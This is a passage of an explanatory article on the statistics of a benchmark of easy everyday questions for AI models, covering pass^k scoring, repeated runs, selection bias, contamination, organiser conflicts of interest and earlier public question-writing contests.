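The ceiling measure, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of k runs is correct. If the runs are independent,

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

This measure suits programming, where automatic tests can pick out the one attempt that works, but it works less well for counting spoons, because a user who needs to ask can't tell which of four answers is right.

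The floor measure, pass^k, is the chance that all k runs are correct:

pass^k = p^k

Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k in 2024 with τ-bench, a test of AI agents in simulated customer service. Unlike the similarly named pass@k, which rises as k grows, pass^k falls.

Family pass^4, the exam's main score, applies the same idea to all 16 answers in a family. If the chances for the four prompts are p₁ to p₄, then for one family

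family pass^4 = (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^4

and the model's score is the average over all 136 families. A single weak prompt does a lot of damage. If a model always answers three of the prompts correctly and gets the fourth right 80% of the time, its single-run accuracy on the family is 95%, but its family pass^4 is 41%.

Family pass@4, the lenient counterpart to family pass^4, presumably requires the model to answer each of the four prompts correctly at least once in four runs. The Family Reliability Gap is family pass@4 minus family pass^4, in percentage points.

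### How six runs produce a score for four

Faisal reports that Google ran each prompt six times on each model for the launch results. That makes 3,264 answers per model and almost 59,000 for all 18. The models had no web search, code or system prompt (the hidden instructions that a company usually places before a user's first message).

The main score concerns four runs, not six. The standard way to get from one to the other is to consider every possible group of four among the six runs and work out the share of groups in which all four answers are correct. There are 15 such groups, written C(6,4). If c of the six runs are correct, the estimate is

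pass^4 ≈ C(c,4) / C(6,4)

With five correct runs, five of the 15 groups contain only correct answers, so the estimate is 0.33. The same method gives pass@4, the share of groups with at least one correct answer.

| Correct runs out of six | pass@1 | pass@4 | pass^4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.33 |
| 4 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.07 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.93 | 0 |
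| 1 | 0.17 | 0.67 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With so few runs, the simpler method of raising the share of correct runs to the fourth power makes models look too reliable. If a model gets a prompt right half the time, its true pass^4 is 0.06. On average, the simpler method would give 0.13, while the method in the table gives 0.06.

Google seems to have used something like the standard estimate. Astra's published score of 92.4% corresponds to 125.7 of the 136 families, and the scores for Gemini 4 Carbon, Claude Fable 5.2 and the weakest model don't correspond to whole numbers of families either, so some families must have earned partial credit. A natural way to award it is to multiply the estimates for a family's four prompts, which gives a family with one wrong answer in its 24 runs a score of 0.33.

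Google also published a margin of error for each model's score. Rojas reports that Google used a bootstrap with 10,000 resamples, clustered by family. Each resample draws 136 families at random from the exam's 136, allowing repeats, and the model's score is calculated on that draw. Some families appear more than once and others not at all, so the score varies a little between draws. The confidence interval is the range that contains the middle 95% of the 10,000 scores.

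The computer draws whole families because the four prompts in a family test the same skill, and a model that fails one is more likely to fail the others. Drawing single prompts would treat all 544 as independent and make the intervals too narrow.

By a rough calculation, the margin of error is at most about 4.5 points either side of Astra's score and 6.7 points either side of Carbon's. The 12-point difference between them is too large to be explained by which families Google happened to include, but a difference of two or three points between neighbouring models could easily be.

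### How many runs an entrant needs

The number of runs needed to see a failure depends on how often the model fails. If it fails 5% of the time, the chance of seeing at least one failure in four runs is 1 − 0.95^4, or 18.5%. An entrant would need 59 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing one.

| True failure rate | Chance of at least one failure in 4 runs | In 20 runs | Runs needed for a 95% chance |
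|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4% | 18% | 299 |
| 5% | 18.5% | 64% | 59 |
| 10% | 34% | 88% | 29 |
| 20% | 59% | 99% | 14 |
| 50% | 94% | over 99% | 5 |

Four runs are a good first screen because an entrant is looking for questions that a model often gets wrong. They miss most of the rare failures but catch nearly all of the questions that the model fails half the time. The next 55 runs are usually better used on new candidates than on a question the model answered correctly all four times.

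Entrants cannot run a model enough times to measure very rare failures. In 2026 Kim, Gu and colleagues studied "five-nines" (99.999%) accuracy and pointed out that measuring such a low failure rate precisely takes a prohibitive number of runs. Even the simplest check, showing with 95% confidence that a model fails no more than once in 100,000 runs, would take about 300,000 runs without an error.

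An entrant should also start a new chat for each run, because a model that can see its previous answer may repeat it or treat the repeated question as a sign that the answer was wrong. For the same reason, the entrant should turn off any memory of earlier chats. Some services let users turn off the randomness in a model's choice of words, but then 20 runs will be nearly identical and show little more than one would.

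Unlike the exam's set-up, ordinary chatbot apps add a system prompt and may search the web or write a short program to count something. *Maximizing LLM Utility While Managing LLM Fallibility* (2026) recommends recording what a model produces before any other part of a system acts on it, because later output reflects the whole system, not just the model. Entrants can usually leave out these extras by using a developer interface. In an app, the best substitute is to turn off search and tools where possible and note which remain on.

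The record should also include the model's exact name, the date and the reasoning setting, since Rojas notes in a later article on the exam that scores change with how much computing a model uses for each answer.

### Why a failed question needs fresh runs

If an entrant picks a question because a model got it wrong, the model will usually do better on it when the entrant runs it again. Suppose an entrant writes 100 questions and the model has a 5% chance of failing each one on any run. After four runs of each question, about 19 questions will have at least one wrong answer, and the model will appear to fail those 19 about 27% of the time. If the entrant runs those 19 again, the failure rate will drop to about 5%.

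The model's failure rate drops in the second round because the entrant kept the questions on which the model was unlucky and discarded the equally difficult ones on which it was lucky. The model hasn't improved. Statisticians call this regression to the mean, and it happens whenever someone selects cases for an extreme result and then measures them again.

Testing several models has a similar effect. If ten models each fail a question 5% of the time, and each is run four times, there is an 87% chance that at least one of them will fail at least once. If an entrant then reports only that model's result, the result will be mostly due to luck.

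Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, distinguishes testing to discover faults from testing to assess reliability. The first four runs are a search for faults. To estimate how often the model fails, the entrant should count only new runs and decide in advance how many to do, since stopping at the first wrong answer would exaggerate the failure rate.

Twenty fresh runs are enough to separate frequent failures from rare ones. One reasonable rule is to keep a question if the model gets it wrong in at least four of the 20 runs. A question with a 5% failure rate would pass less than 2% of the time, while one with a 30% failure rate would pass 89% of the time. The rule rejects about four in ten questions with a 20% failure rate, which may be too strict for an entrant with few candidate questions.

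Even twenty runs give only a rough estimate of how often a model fails. If it miscounts the spoons in six of them, the observed failure rate is 30%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 15% to 52%. "Wrong in 6 of 20 fresh runs" is therefore a better description than "wrong 30% of the time", because judges can see how many runs the figure is based on.

If all six wrong answers are "12", the model is probably making the same mistake each time, such as counting two crossed spoons as one. Six different numbers would suggest that it is guessing.

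Variants provide a further check if the entrant writes them after choosing the seed and keeps them whatever the result. Their results don't need the same correction because the entrant didn't pick them for their failures. An entrant who wrote ten variants and kept the three that failed most would again be selecting for failure. Running the seed and three variants six times each, as in the exam, takes 24 runs per model, or 72 for a panel of three.

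### What the 18 models scored

The leading models have similar scores on single runs. Faisal reports that GPT-6.2 Astra answered 97.8% of prompts correctly, GPT-6.2 Sol 97.3%, and Google's Gemini 4 Neon 96.8%.

The models' scores differ much more on family pass^4, from 92.4% for Astra down to 80.5% for Gemini 4 Carbon in fifth place. Carbon, Google's flagship, ranked below Neon, so a company's leading model isn't necessarily its most reliable on easy questions.

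The order on Kaggle's live leaderboard had not changed by 28 November, and the top three in Rojas's article of 4 December were still Astra, Sol and Neon.

Both journalists make Astra sound less accurate than it is. Faisal writes that the best model "fails nearly 8% of the time", and Rojas writes that it gets about one easy question in 13 wrong. Those figures are the share of families that Astra failed, and a model needs 16 correct answers to pass a family. Astra gave a wrong answer in 2.2% of runs, or about one in 45.

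Low family pass^4 scores also need careful interpretation, because a model can score low while answering most questions correctly. If a model's errors were spread evenly, a single-run accuracy of 90% would produce a family pass^4 of about 18.5%, almost the same as the weakest model's 18.6%.

The Family Reliability Gap ranged from 7.6 points for Astra to 80.1 for the weakest model. It currently adds little information beyond the main score, because Kelly and colleagues found that family pass@4 was between 98.5% and 100% for all 12 models they chose as representative. The gap is therefore roughly 100 minus family pass^4.

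The high ceiling helps to answer one of the researchers' questions, whether models fail easy tasks because they lack the ability or because they use it inconsistently. Even the weakest model could solve almost every family when it had four tries at each prompt, which points to inconsistency. Lucky guesses may account for some of this. A model that guesses among three plausible numbers has an 80% chance of hitting the right one at least once in four tries, but only about a 41% chance of doing so on all four prompts in a family. Guessing alone therefore can't explain a ceiling above 98%.

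### Astra's errors are concentrated in a few families

Astra's two scores imply that its errors are concentrated in a small number of families. If every answer had the same independent 2.2% chance of being wrong, Astra would get all 16 answers right in about 70% of families (0.978^16), but it did so in 92.4%.

This works because several errors in the same family lower the score little more than one error does. Consider two models that both have a pass@1 of 75%. The first has a 75% chance of answering each question correctly, so its pass^4 is 32%. The second always gets half of the questions right and has a 50% chance on each of the rest, so its pass^4 is 53%.

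The same ambiguity affects any score from one run per question. *Maximizing LLM Utility While Managing LLM Fallibility* gives the example of GPT-4, whose first plans were valid for 40 of 100 problems in Blocksworld, a puzzle about stacking blocks. That result gives an estimated reliability of 0.40, but it cannot show whether GPT-4 would solve the same 40 problems every time or a different 40 each time.

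Astra's 2.2% error rate over 3,264 runs means about 72 wrong answers. If these were spread evenly and at random, they would have affected about 56 of the 136 families. But Astra lost only about 10.3 families' worth of credit, and under the standard estimate, even one wrong answer removes at least two-thirds of a family's credit. The errors were therefore confined to roughly 15 families at most, and in those families Astra must have been wrong in at least 20% of runs on average.

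Astra will answer most easy questions correctly no matter how many times they are run, but it should fail fairly often on a question that exposes one of its weaknesses. If it fails 20% of the time, an entrant who runs the question 14 times has a 95% chance of seeing at least one wrong answer.

The other leading models show the same pattern. All of the top five scored above 80% on family pass^4. If their errors had been spread evenly, even the most accurate of them would have scored only 70%.

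Some of this clustering may come from how Google chose the seeds. Astra can probably answer most of the questions that the older models failed, and the few it still gets wrong would account for nearly all of its errors. A new set of easy questions might show a different pattern.

Kim and colleagues found that weaker models, including gpt-oss-20b and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, failed systematically rather than randomly on school maths problems with changeable numbers. By focusing their tests on versions of a problem that were likely to cause failures, they needed up to 156 times fewer runs than if they had sampled all versions equally.

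An entrant can borrow this idea by trying several similar questions after one confirmed failure, before moving to another skill. If a model miscounts crossed spoons, the entrant could next ask about crossed pencils, overlapping keys or a tangle of charging cables. Each new question still needs its own fresh runs.

### Whether small errors compound

Clustering also matters for Rojas's point that small error rates compound over many steps. Astra got all 16 answers in a family right far more often than multiplying the chances for each answer would predict, because the 16 answers are repeated attempts at four versions of one task. A model that can do the task well will usually get all of them right. Errors can still compound in a real job, where the steps are more varied and each new kind of step may be one the model does badly.

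Suppose a simplified version of Astra fails 25% of the time on 12 of the 136 families and never fails on the others, which matches Astra's overall error rate of 2.2%. A job that repeats one kind of step 16 times will always succeed if that step comes from one of the other 124 families. A job with 16 steps drawn at random from the whole exam will succeed about 70% of the time on average, as multiplying the 97.8% success rate across 16 steps predicts.

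Clustering makes the failures of varied jobs easier to predict, but it doesn't make the jobs more likely to succeed on average. About 23% of those random jobs would contain no weak step and would always work. Each of the rest would contain at least one step that fails a quarter of the time, and finding and replacing those steps could make the whole job reliable.

Asking the model several times helps less when its errors are clustered. If Astra's errors were evenly spread, taking the majority answer from three runs would cut its error rate from 2.2% to about 0.14%. In the simplified version, where the errors fall in 12 families, it would cut the rate only to about 1.4%, because a model that fails 25% of the time within those families often makes the same mistake twice.

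These calculations probably overstate the risk in ordinary work, because a typical step should cause fewer errors than an exam question and an agent can correct some of its mistakes. But an early mistake can also make later steps harder, which the multiplication leaves out. The exam's scores support Rojas's general point about long and varied tasks, but they don't show the failure rate for any particular task.

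## What entries can add to the exam

The hackathon has not yet produced any known additions to the exam. Press coverage up to 4 December doesn't describe any entries, and Google has not announced any changes to the exam based on one. But the exam has clear gaps that good entries could fill.

### Why the exam needs new questions

GPT-6.2 Astra earned credit for 92.4% of the exam's families, so a better model could gain only about ten more. If Astra's successor passed five of those ten and still passed all the others, its score would rise to about 96%, but this would be weak evidence of an improvement. When two equally reliable models differ on five families, one of them will pass all five about 6% of the time by luck.

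New questions would leave more room for improvement. If Google added 50 families and Astra passed half of them, Astra's score would fall to about 81%, and a better model could beat Astra by about 35 families instead of ten.

Astra would be no worse than before, but people might mistake a harder exam for a decline in the models. To avoid this, Google would need to run older models on the new version too, or report the old and new families separately.

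Even a few good entries would help. Ten new families that Astra always failed would double the credit it loses. Google's researchers screened their seeds against models from spring 2026, and Astra now answers most of those seeds correctly, but entrants can test their questions on Astra itself.

Entries could also fill gaps in the exam's coverage. The exam has only two families on causes and hypothetical cases. A model that could pass 75% of such families would have a 56% chance of passing both and appearing perfect at the skill. With ten families, its chance of a perfect score would fall to about 6%.

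The exam has no families for analogical reasoning, although Kelly and colleagues wrote seeds for it. One possible reason for dropping those seeds is that people disagreed about the answers. If they did, a new question on analogies would need especially careful testing on people.

The public may also notice mistakes that Google's researchers missed. The researchers based their list of skills partly on social media posts, which are often written to make a model look silly. Someone who uses a chatbot to read bus timetables or medicine labels may have seen mistakes that seemed too dull to post.

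Entrants could also contribute human answers. When Google launched its spring hackathon, it proposed comparing AI systems with a demographically representative sample of adults. If an entrant asked ten friends, their individual answers would help Google decide which questions to test on more people, even though ten friends are not a representative sample.

### Private and public questions

Google keeps 432 of its prompts private and has published the other 112. A contest makes secrecy harder, because entrants may post the questions they write online. Companies train models on web text, so a later model's training data may include a posted question and its answer.

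Reddy M and Karmakar looked for signs that questions from MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test of academic and professional subjects, had leaked into training data. Under a deliberately strict rule, they classed 13.8% of the questions as contaminated, meaning they had probably leaked. The figure was 66.7% in the worst-affected subject. A different method showed signs of memorisation for 72.5% of the questions.

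The result depends heavily on the method, with one giving 13.8% and the other 72.5%, and the higher figure may include questions that models found familiar. But even the lower figure is about one question in seven. MMLU has been public since 2020, so a question posted this month would presumably take some time to become as familiar.

A new question is a clean test of existing models, even if its author posts it publicly. But if Google adds a public entry to the exam in 2027, a high score from a model trained that year may be partly due to memory.

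Neither Rojas nor Faisal says whether entries will stay private. Until entrants have checked the rules, they are safest keeping their questions off social media and turning off any setting that lets a chatbot's owner train on conversations. Running a question 20 times on each of three models sends it to AI companies 60 times.

Google's own private prompts face a similar risk. To test a rival's model, Google normally has to send the prompts to that company's servers, so they are private only in the sense that they are unpublished. Keeping them secret depends partly on the companies not training on them. The companies don't receive the answers, but they could easily work them out because the questions are easy.

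An entry that had become public would still be useful, because Google could write new questions that test the same skill with new pictures.

The organisers of Humanity's Last Exam faced the same problem and split the questions they accepted into a public set and a private set. One contributor's personal page, also called *Humanity's Last Exam*, reports that 12 of the contributor's 14 accepted questions became public and two stayed private. Scale Labs, Scale AI's research arm, says the private set is meant to combat contamination and "benchmark hacking", meaning attempts to raise a score without improving the model.

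Google could detect memorisation by comparing scores on its public and private prompts, but the public set is small. If Google didn't split families between the two sets, the 112 public prompts make up 28 families. By a rough calculation, a model that scores like Astra would need to do about 11 points better on the public families than on the private ones for luck to be an unlikely explanation. Astra could not show a gap that large, because even a perfect score on the public families would be less than ten points above its private score.

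Secrecy also makes faulty prompts harder to find. Outside researchers found many of the wrong answers in Humanity's Last Exam because they could read the questions. They cannot check Google's 432 private prompts, but they can use the 112 public ones as a sample. If they found no faults in those, the share of faulty prompts in the whole exam would probably be below 3%. About a dozen private prompts could still be faulty, or somewhat more if faults tend to affect whole families of prompts.

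### Does choosing questions by failure make the exam unfair?

The main objection to collecting only questions that models get wrong is that it makes models look worse than they are in ordinary use.

Chatbots that scored above 90% on popular tests did very badly on Humanity's Last Exam at first. The University of Sydney (2026) attributes this to the organisers' rule of keeping only questions that models failed.

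Choosing questions that a particular model fails can also be unfair to that model. Suppose models A and B each fail 20 of 1,000 easy questions, including five that both fail. If an entrant tests only A and keeps the 20 questions it fails, A scores 0% on the new set and B scores 75%, although they score the same on the original 1,000.

Google's exam may have a mild form of this problem. The panel that screened its seeds had two models from Google, two from Anthropic and one from OpenAI. Weaknesses of Google's and Anthropic's models therefore had twice as many chances to enter the exam as those of OpenAI's. If new models share weaknesses with older ones from the same company, this would have helped OpenAI.

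OpenAI's models took the top two places at launch, which fits both this explanation and the simpler one that they are more reliable. The scores alone are not enough to distinguish the two. Google could check by ranking the models only on the seeds that GPT-5.5 failed. If Astra still led on questions that its predecessor got wrong, the panel would be an unlikely explanation for its lead.

The hackathon could create a larger bias, because entrants will probably test their questions on whichever chatbot they already use. If most of them use ChatGPT, the winning questions will be biased against OpenAI's models.

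Google can correct for this by running every plausible entry on every model before choosing among them. Running 500 entries six times on each of 18 models would take 54,000 runs, slightly fewer than Google made for the launch. Google could then give each company's failures equal weight. Entrants can help by naming every model they tried, including those that answered correctly.

The best reply to the general objection is that a collection of failures, unlike a survey, is meant to show that a weakness exists and whether later models still have it. It can't measure how often a model is wrong in daily use, and neither Google nor an entrant should use it for that.

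How much a weakness matters also depends on how often people run into it. Suppose a model miscounts crossed objects 30% of the time, but only one in 500 everyday questions involves counting them. This weakness would then cause a wrong answer to about one in 1,700 everyday questions. Measuring the overall error rate would require marking the model's answers to a random sample of the questions people ask.

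Questions that a model gets wrong are more useful than random questions for tracking whether its failures have been fixed. If a company's model answers 98% of random easy questions correctly, it will miss about two in a sample of 100, too few to show whether the next model is better. A set of 100 questions that the model often fails would show a real improvement much more clearly. Google would first need to run the old model on those questions again to measure how often it fails.

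It would also need new questions on the same skill. A company might train its next model on the published spoon question, and the model would then answer that question correctly without getting better at counting. If the model also counted forks and keys correctly in new photographs, the company would have improved the model's counting.

zxsimon, who won a track prize in the spring hackathon, raises a related concern. A high score on a benchmark doesn't guarantee good results in real work, and the link weakens as the test becomes less like the work. The blogger suggests that a good test should either closely match how people will use the model or give stable results when the prompt and its context change. By zxsimon's own account, the winning benchmark did neither.

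Google's exam partly meets the second condition because it includes variants. An entry could meet the first if it came from a real task. For example, a question about which bus reaches the hospital before 10 a.m. is probably a better test of a chatbot's usefulness than one about the third letter of each word on a sign, even if models fail both equally often.

### Google's role as organiser

Google will presumably choose the winners, and it decides which questions enter an exam that ranks its own models against its rivals'. It also holds the private prompts, so its staff could in principle train Gemini on them while other companies could not.

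The launch scores are good evidence that Google hasn't trained Gemini 4 Carbon on the answers. The model lost credit worth about 26 families, and a model trained on the answers would probably have lost very little. Google also screened the seeds against two of its own models, which is more likely to have lowered its models' scores than raised them.

These results are less reassuring about future versions of the exam, because Google can now see which models fail which questions and could unintentionally change the ranking. Suppose Google adds 50 families from the hackathon and, to keep the exam hard, picks only ones that Astra, the current leader, fails. Astra's score would drop to about 68%. If Carbon passed half of the new families, it would score about 72% and overtake Astra, even though neither model had changed.

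A company could choose such questions simply because it wants a harder exam, so good intentions would not prevent this. It would be fairer to publish the rule for choosing questions before testing the entries, then apply it equally to models from several companies. Google could also let an outside group check the private prompts and run the tests.

Independent organisers are better placed, though they may also have interests. The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, which ran Humanity's Last Exam, had no leading chatbot to promote, but Scale AI sold training data to companies that did.

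### Earlier public question hunts

Three earlier contests give some idea of what the hackathon might produce, though they required more work than submitting a single easy question and offered different rewards.

| Contest | Task | Prizes | What came of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam, from 2024 | Write expert-level questions that leading models fail | $500,000 pool, and co-authorship | 2,500 questions in the final set |
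| Google DeepMind and Kaggle, spring 2026 | Build a benchmark for one of five mental abilities | $200,000 | Complete benchmarks, including games and a scheduling test |
| DEV and Kaggle, autumn 2026 | Build a benchmark and write about the findings | $2,500 for five winners | Winners not widely reported |

#### Humanity's Last Exam

Contributors to *Humanity's Last Exam* made about 70,000 attempts to write a question that leading models would get wrong. About 13,000 questions succeeded and went to expert reviewers. The final set has 2,500 questions, or about one for every 28 attempts.

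Entrants in Google's hackathon are supposed to submit only questions that models fail, so they do the first stage themselves. If Google then kept a fifth of what they submit, it would need about 250 entries to get 50 new seeds. Its researchers kept 42% of their own seeds, and at that rate 120 entries would be enough. The public will probably do worse than the researchers, so 250 seems the safer guess.

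The rewards attracted people with rare knowledge, but later audits found that wrong answers still got through. According to the University of Sydney, nearly 1,000 experts took part. The contributor with 14 accepted questions, many of them about computational game theory, received $500. Google is offering merchandise, which may be enough because anyone can write a question about everyday objects.

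#### The spring hackathon

The hackathon on mental abilities is the closest precedent because Ryan Burnell and Oran Kelly, who announced it for Google DeepMind, are also authors of the technical report on Humanity's First Exam. The hackathon accepted entries from 17 March to 16 April 2026, with results due on 1 June. The top two entries in each of the five tracks were to receive $10,000 each, and the four best overall $25,000 each.

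zxsimon's winning entry, Turn Bench, consists of simple turn-based games. In one set, the player either gathers resources or spends several turns building a farm that will produce them, and the goal changes partway through. Five people who tried the games found them trivial, but some leading models did badly. In one game, Claude Haiku wrote that its farm had been a critical mistake, then kept building it even though it could no longer finish in time.

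In the games, Claude Haiku identified its mistake but didn't change its plan, a kind of failure that a single question would not reveal. Humanity's First Exam has only single questions with single answers, so entries like Turn Bench would not fit its present form.

Turn Bench was also expensive to run. It has eight variants with 100 scenarios each, and a game could last more than 20 turns, so one full test of a model could take around 16,000 replies. Kaggle gave zxsimon a larger computing budget to finish. Testing an everyday question 20 times takes only 20 short replies, so many more people can afford to take part in the new hackathon.

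Another entrant tested planning by having models schedule employees' shifts. *Kaggle AGI Progress 2026* (2026) reports that the schedules ranged from 105 to 3,360 slots. A program generated the problems and calculated the best possible answer to each, so it could give partial credit on a scale from 0 to 100. The average score across all models fell from 81.5 on small schedules to 28.6 on large ones.

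This design is useful for an exam that needs regular renewal, because when models master one size of schedule, the author can generate larger ones without writing a new test. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 100 on the small schedules but only 53.8 on the large ones.

The method is of limited use for Google's purpose, because few people could fill 3,360 shifts by common sense. A program could instead draw new clock faces or tangles of string that stay easy for people. Google could publish an example and keep the rest private, or draw new pictures for every test. A company could still train its models on similar drawings, so Google would also need real photographs to check whether the skill carried over.

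#### The DEV challenge

DEV Community's *Join the Kaggle Benchmarking Challenge* ran from 23 September to 11 October 2026 on DEV, a website where programmers publish articles. Entrants had to build a benchmark on Kaggle, run it on models and write a post about the results. One suggested subject was "that one weird failure mode you keep running into", which is close to what Google is asking for now.

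The DEV challenge put more weight on explanation. Entrants had to say why they chose the task and the models, what surprised them and what they would measure next. The organisers wrote that the best entries would do more than report numbers.

Google's judges may not require any of this, but a short explanation would make a question more useful to the people who maintain the exam. For example, "Three models count 12 spoons instead of 13, and all three get it right when no spoons cross" suggests what is going wrong and what to test next. Without the explanation, Google would have to work that out from the question and a list of wrong answers.

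All three contests had closing dates, but AI companies release new models throughout the year. IntuitionLabs reports that Humanity's Last Exam moved to continuous submissions in October 2025 with the launch of HLE-Rolling. Google's seeds were about six months old when the exam came out, and questions collected this December may be just as dated by next summer. Accepting questions year-round would probably keep the exam more current than a three-week contest could.
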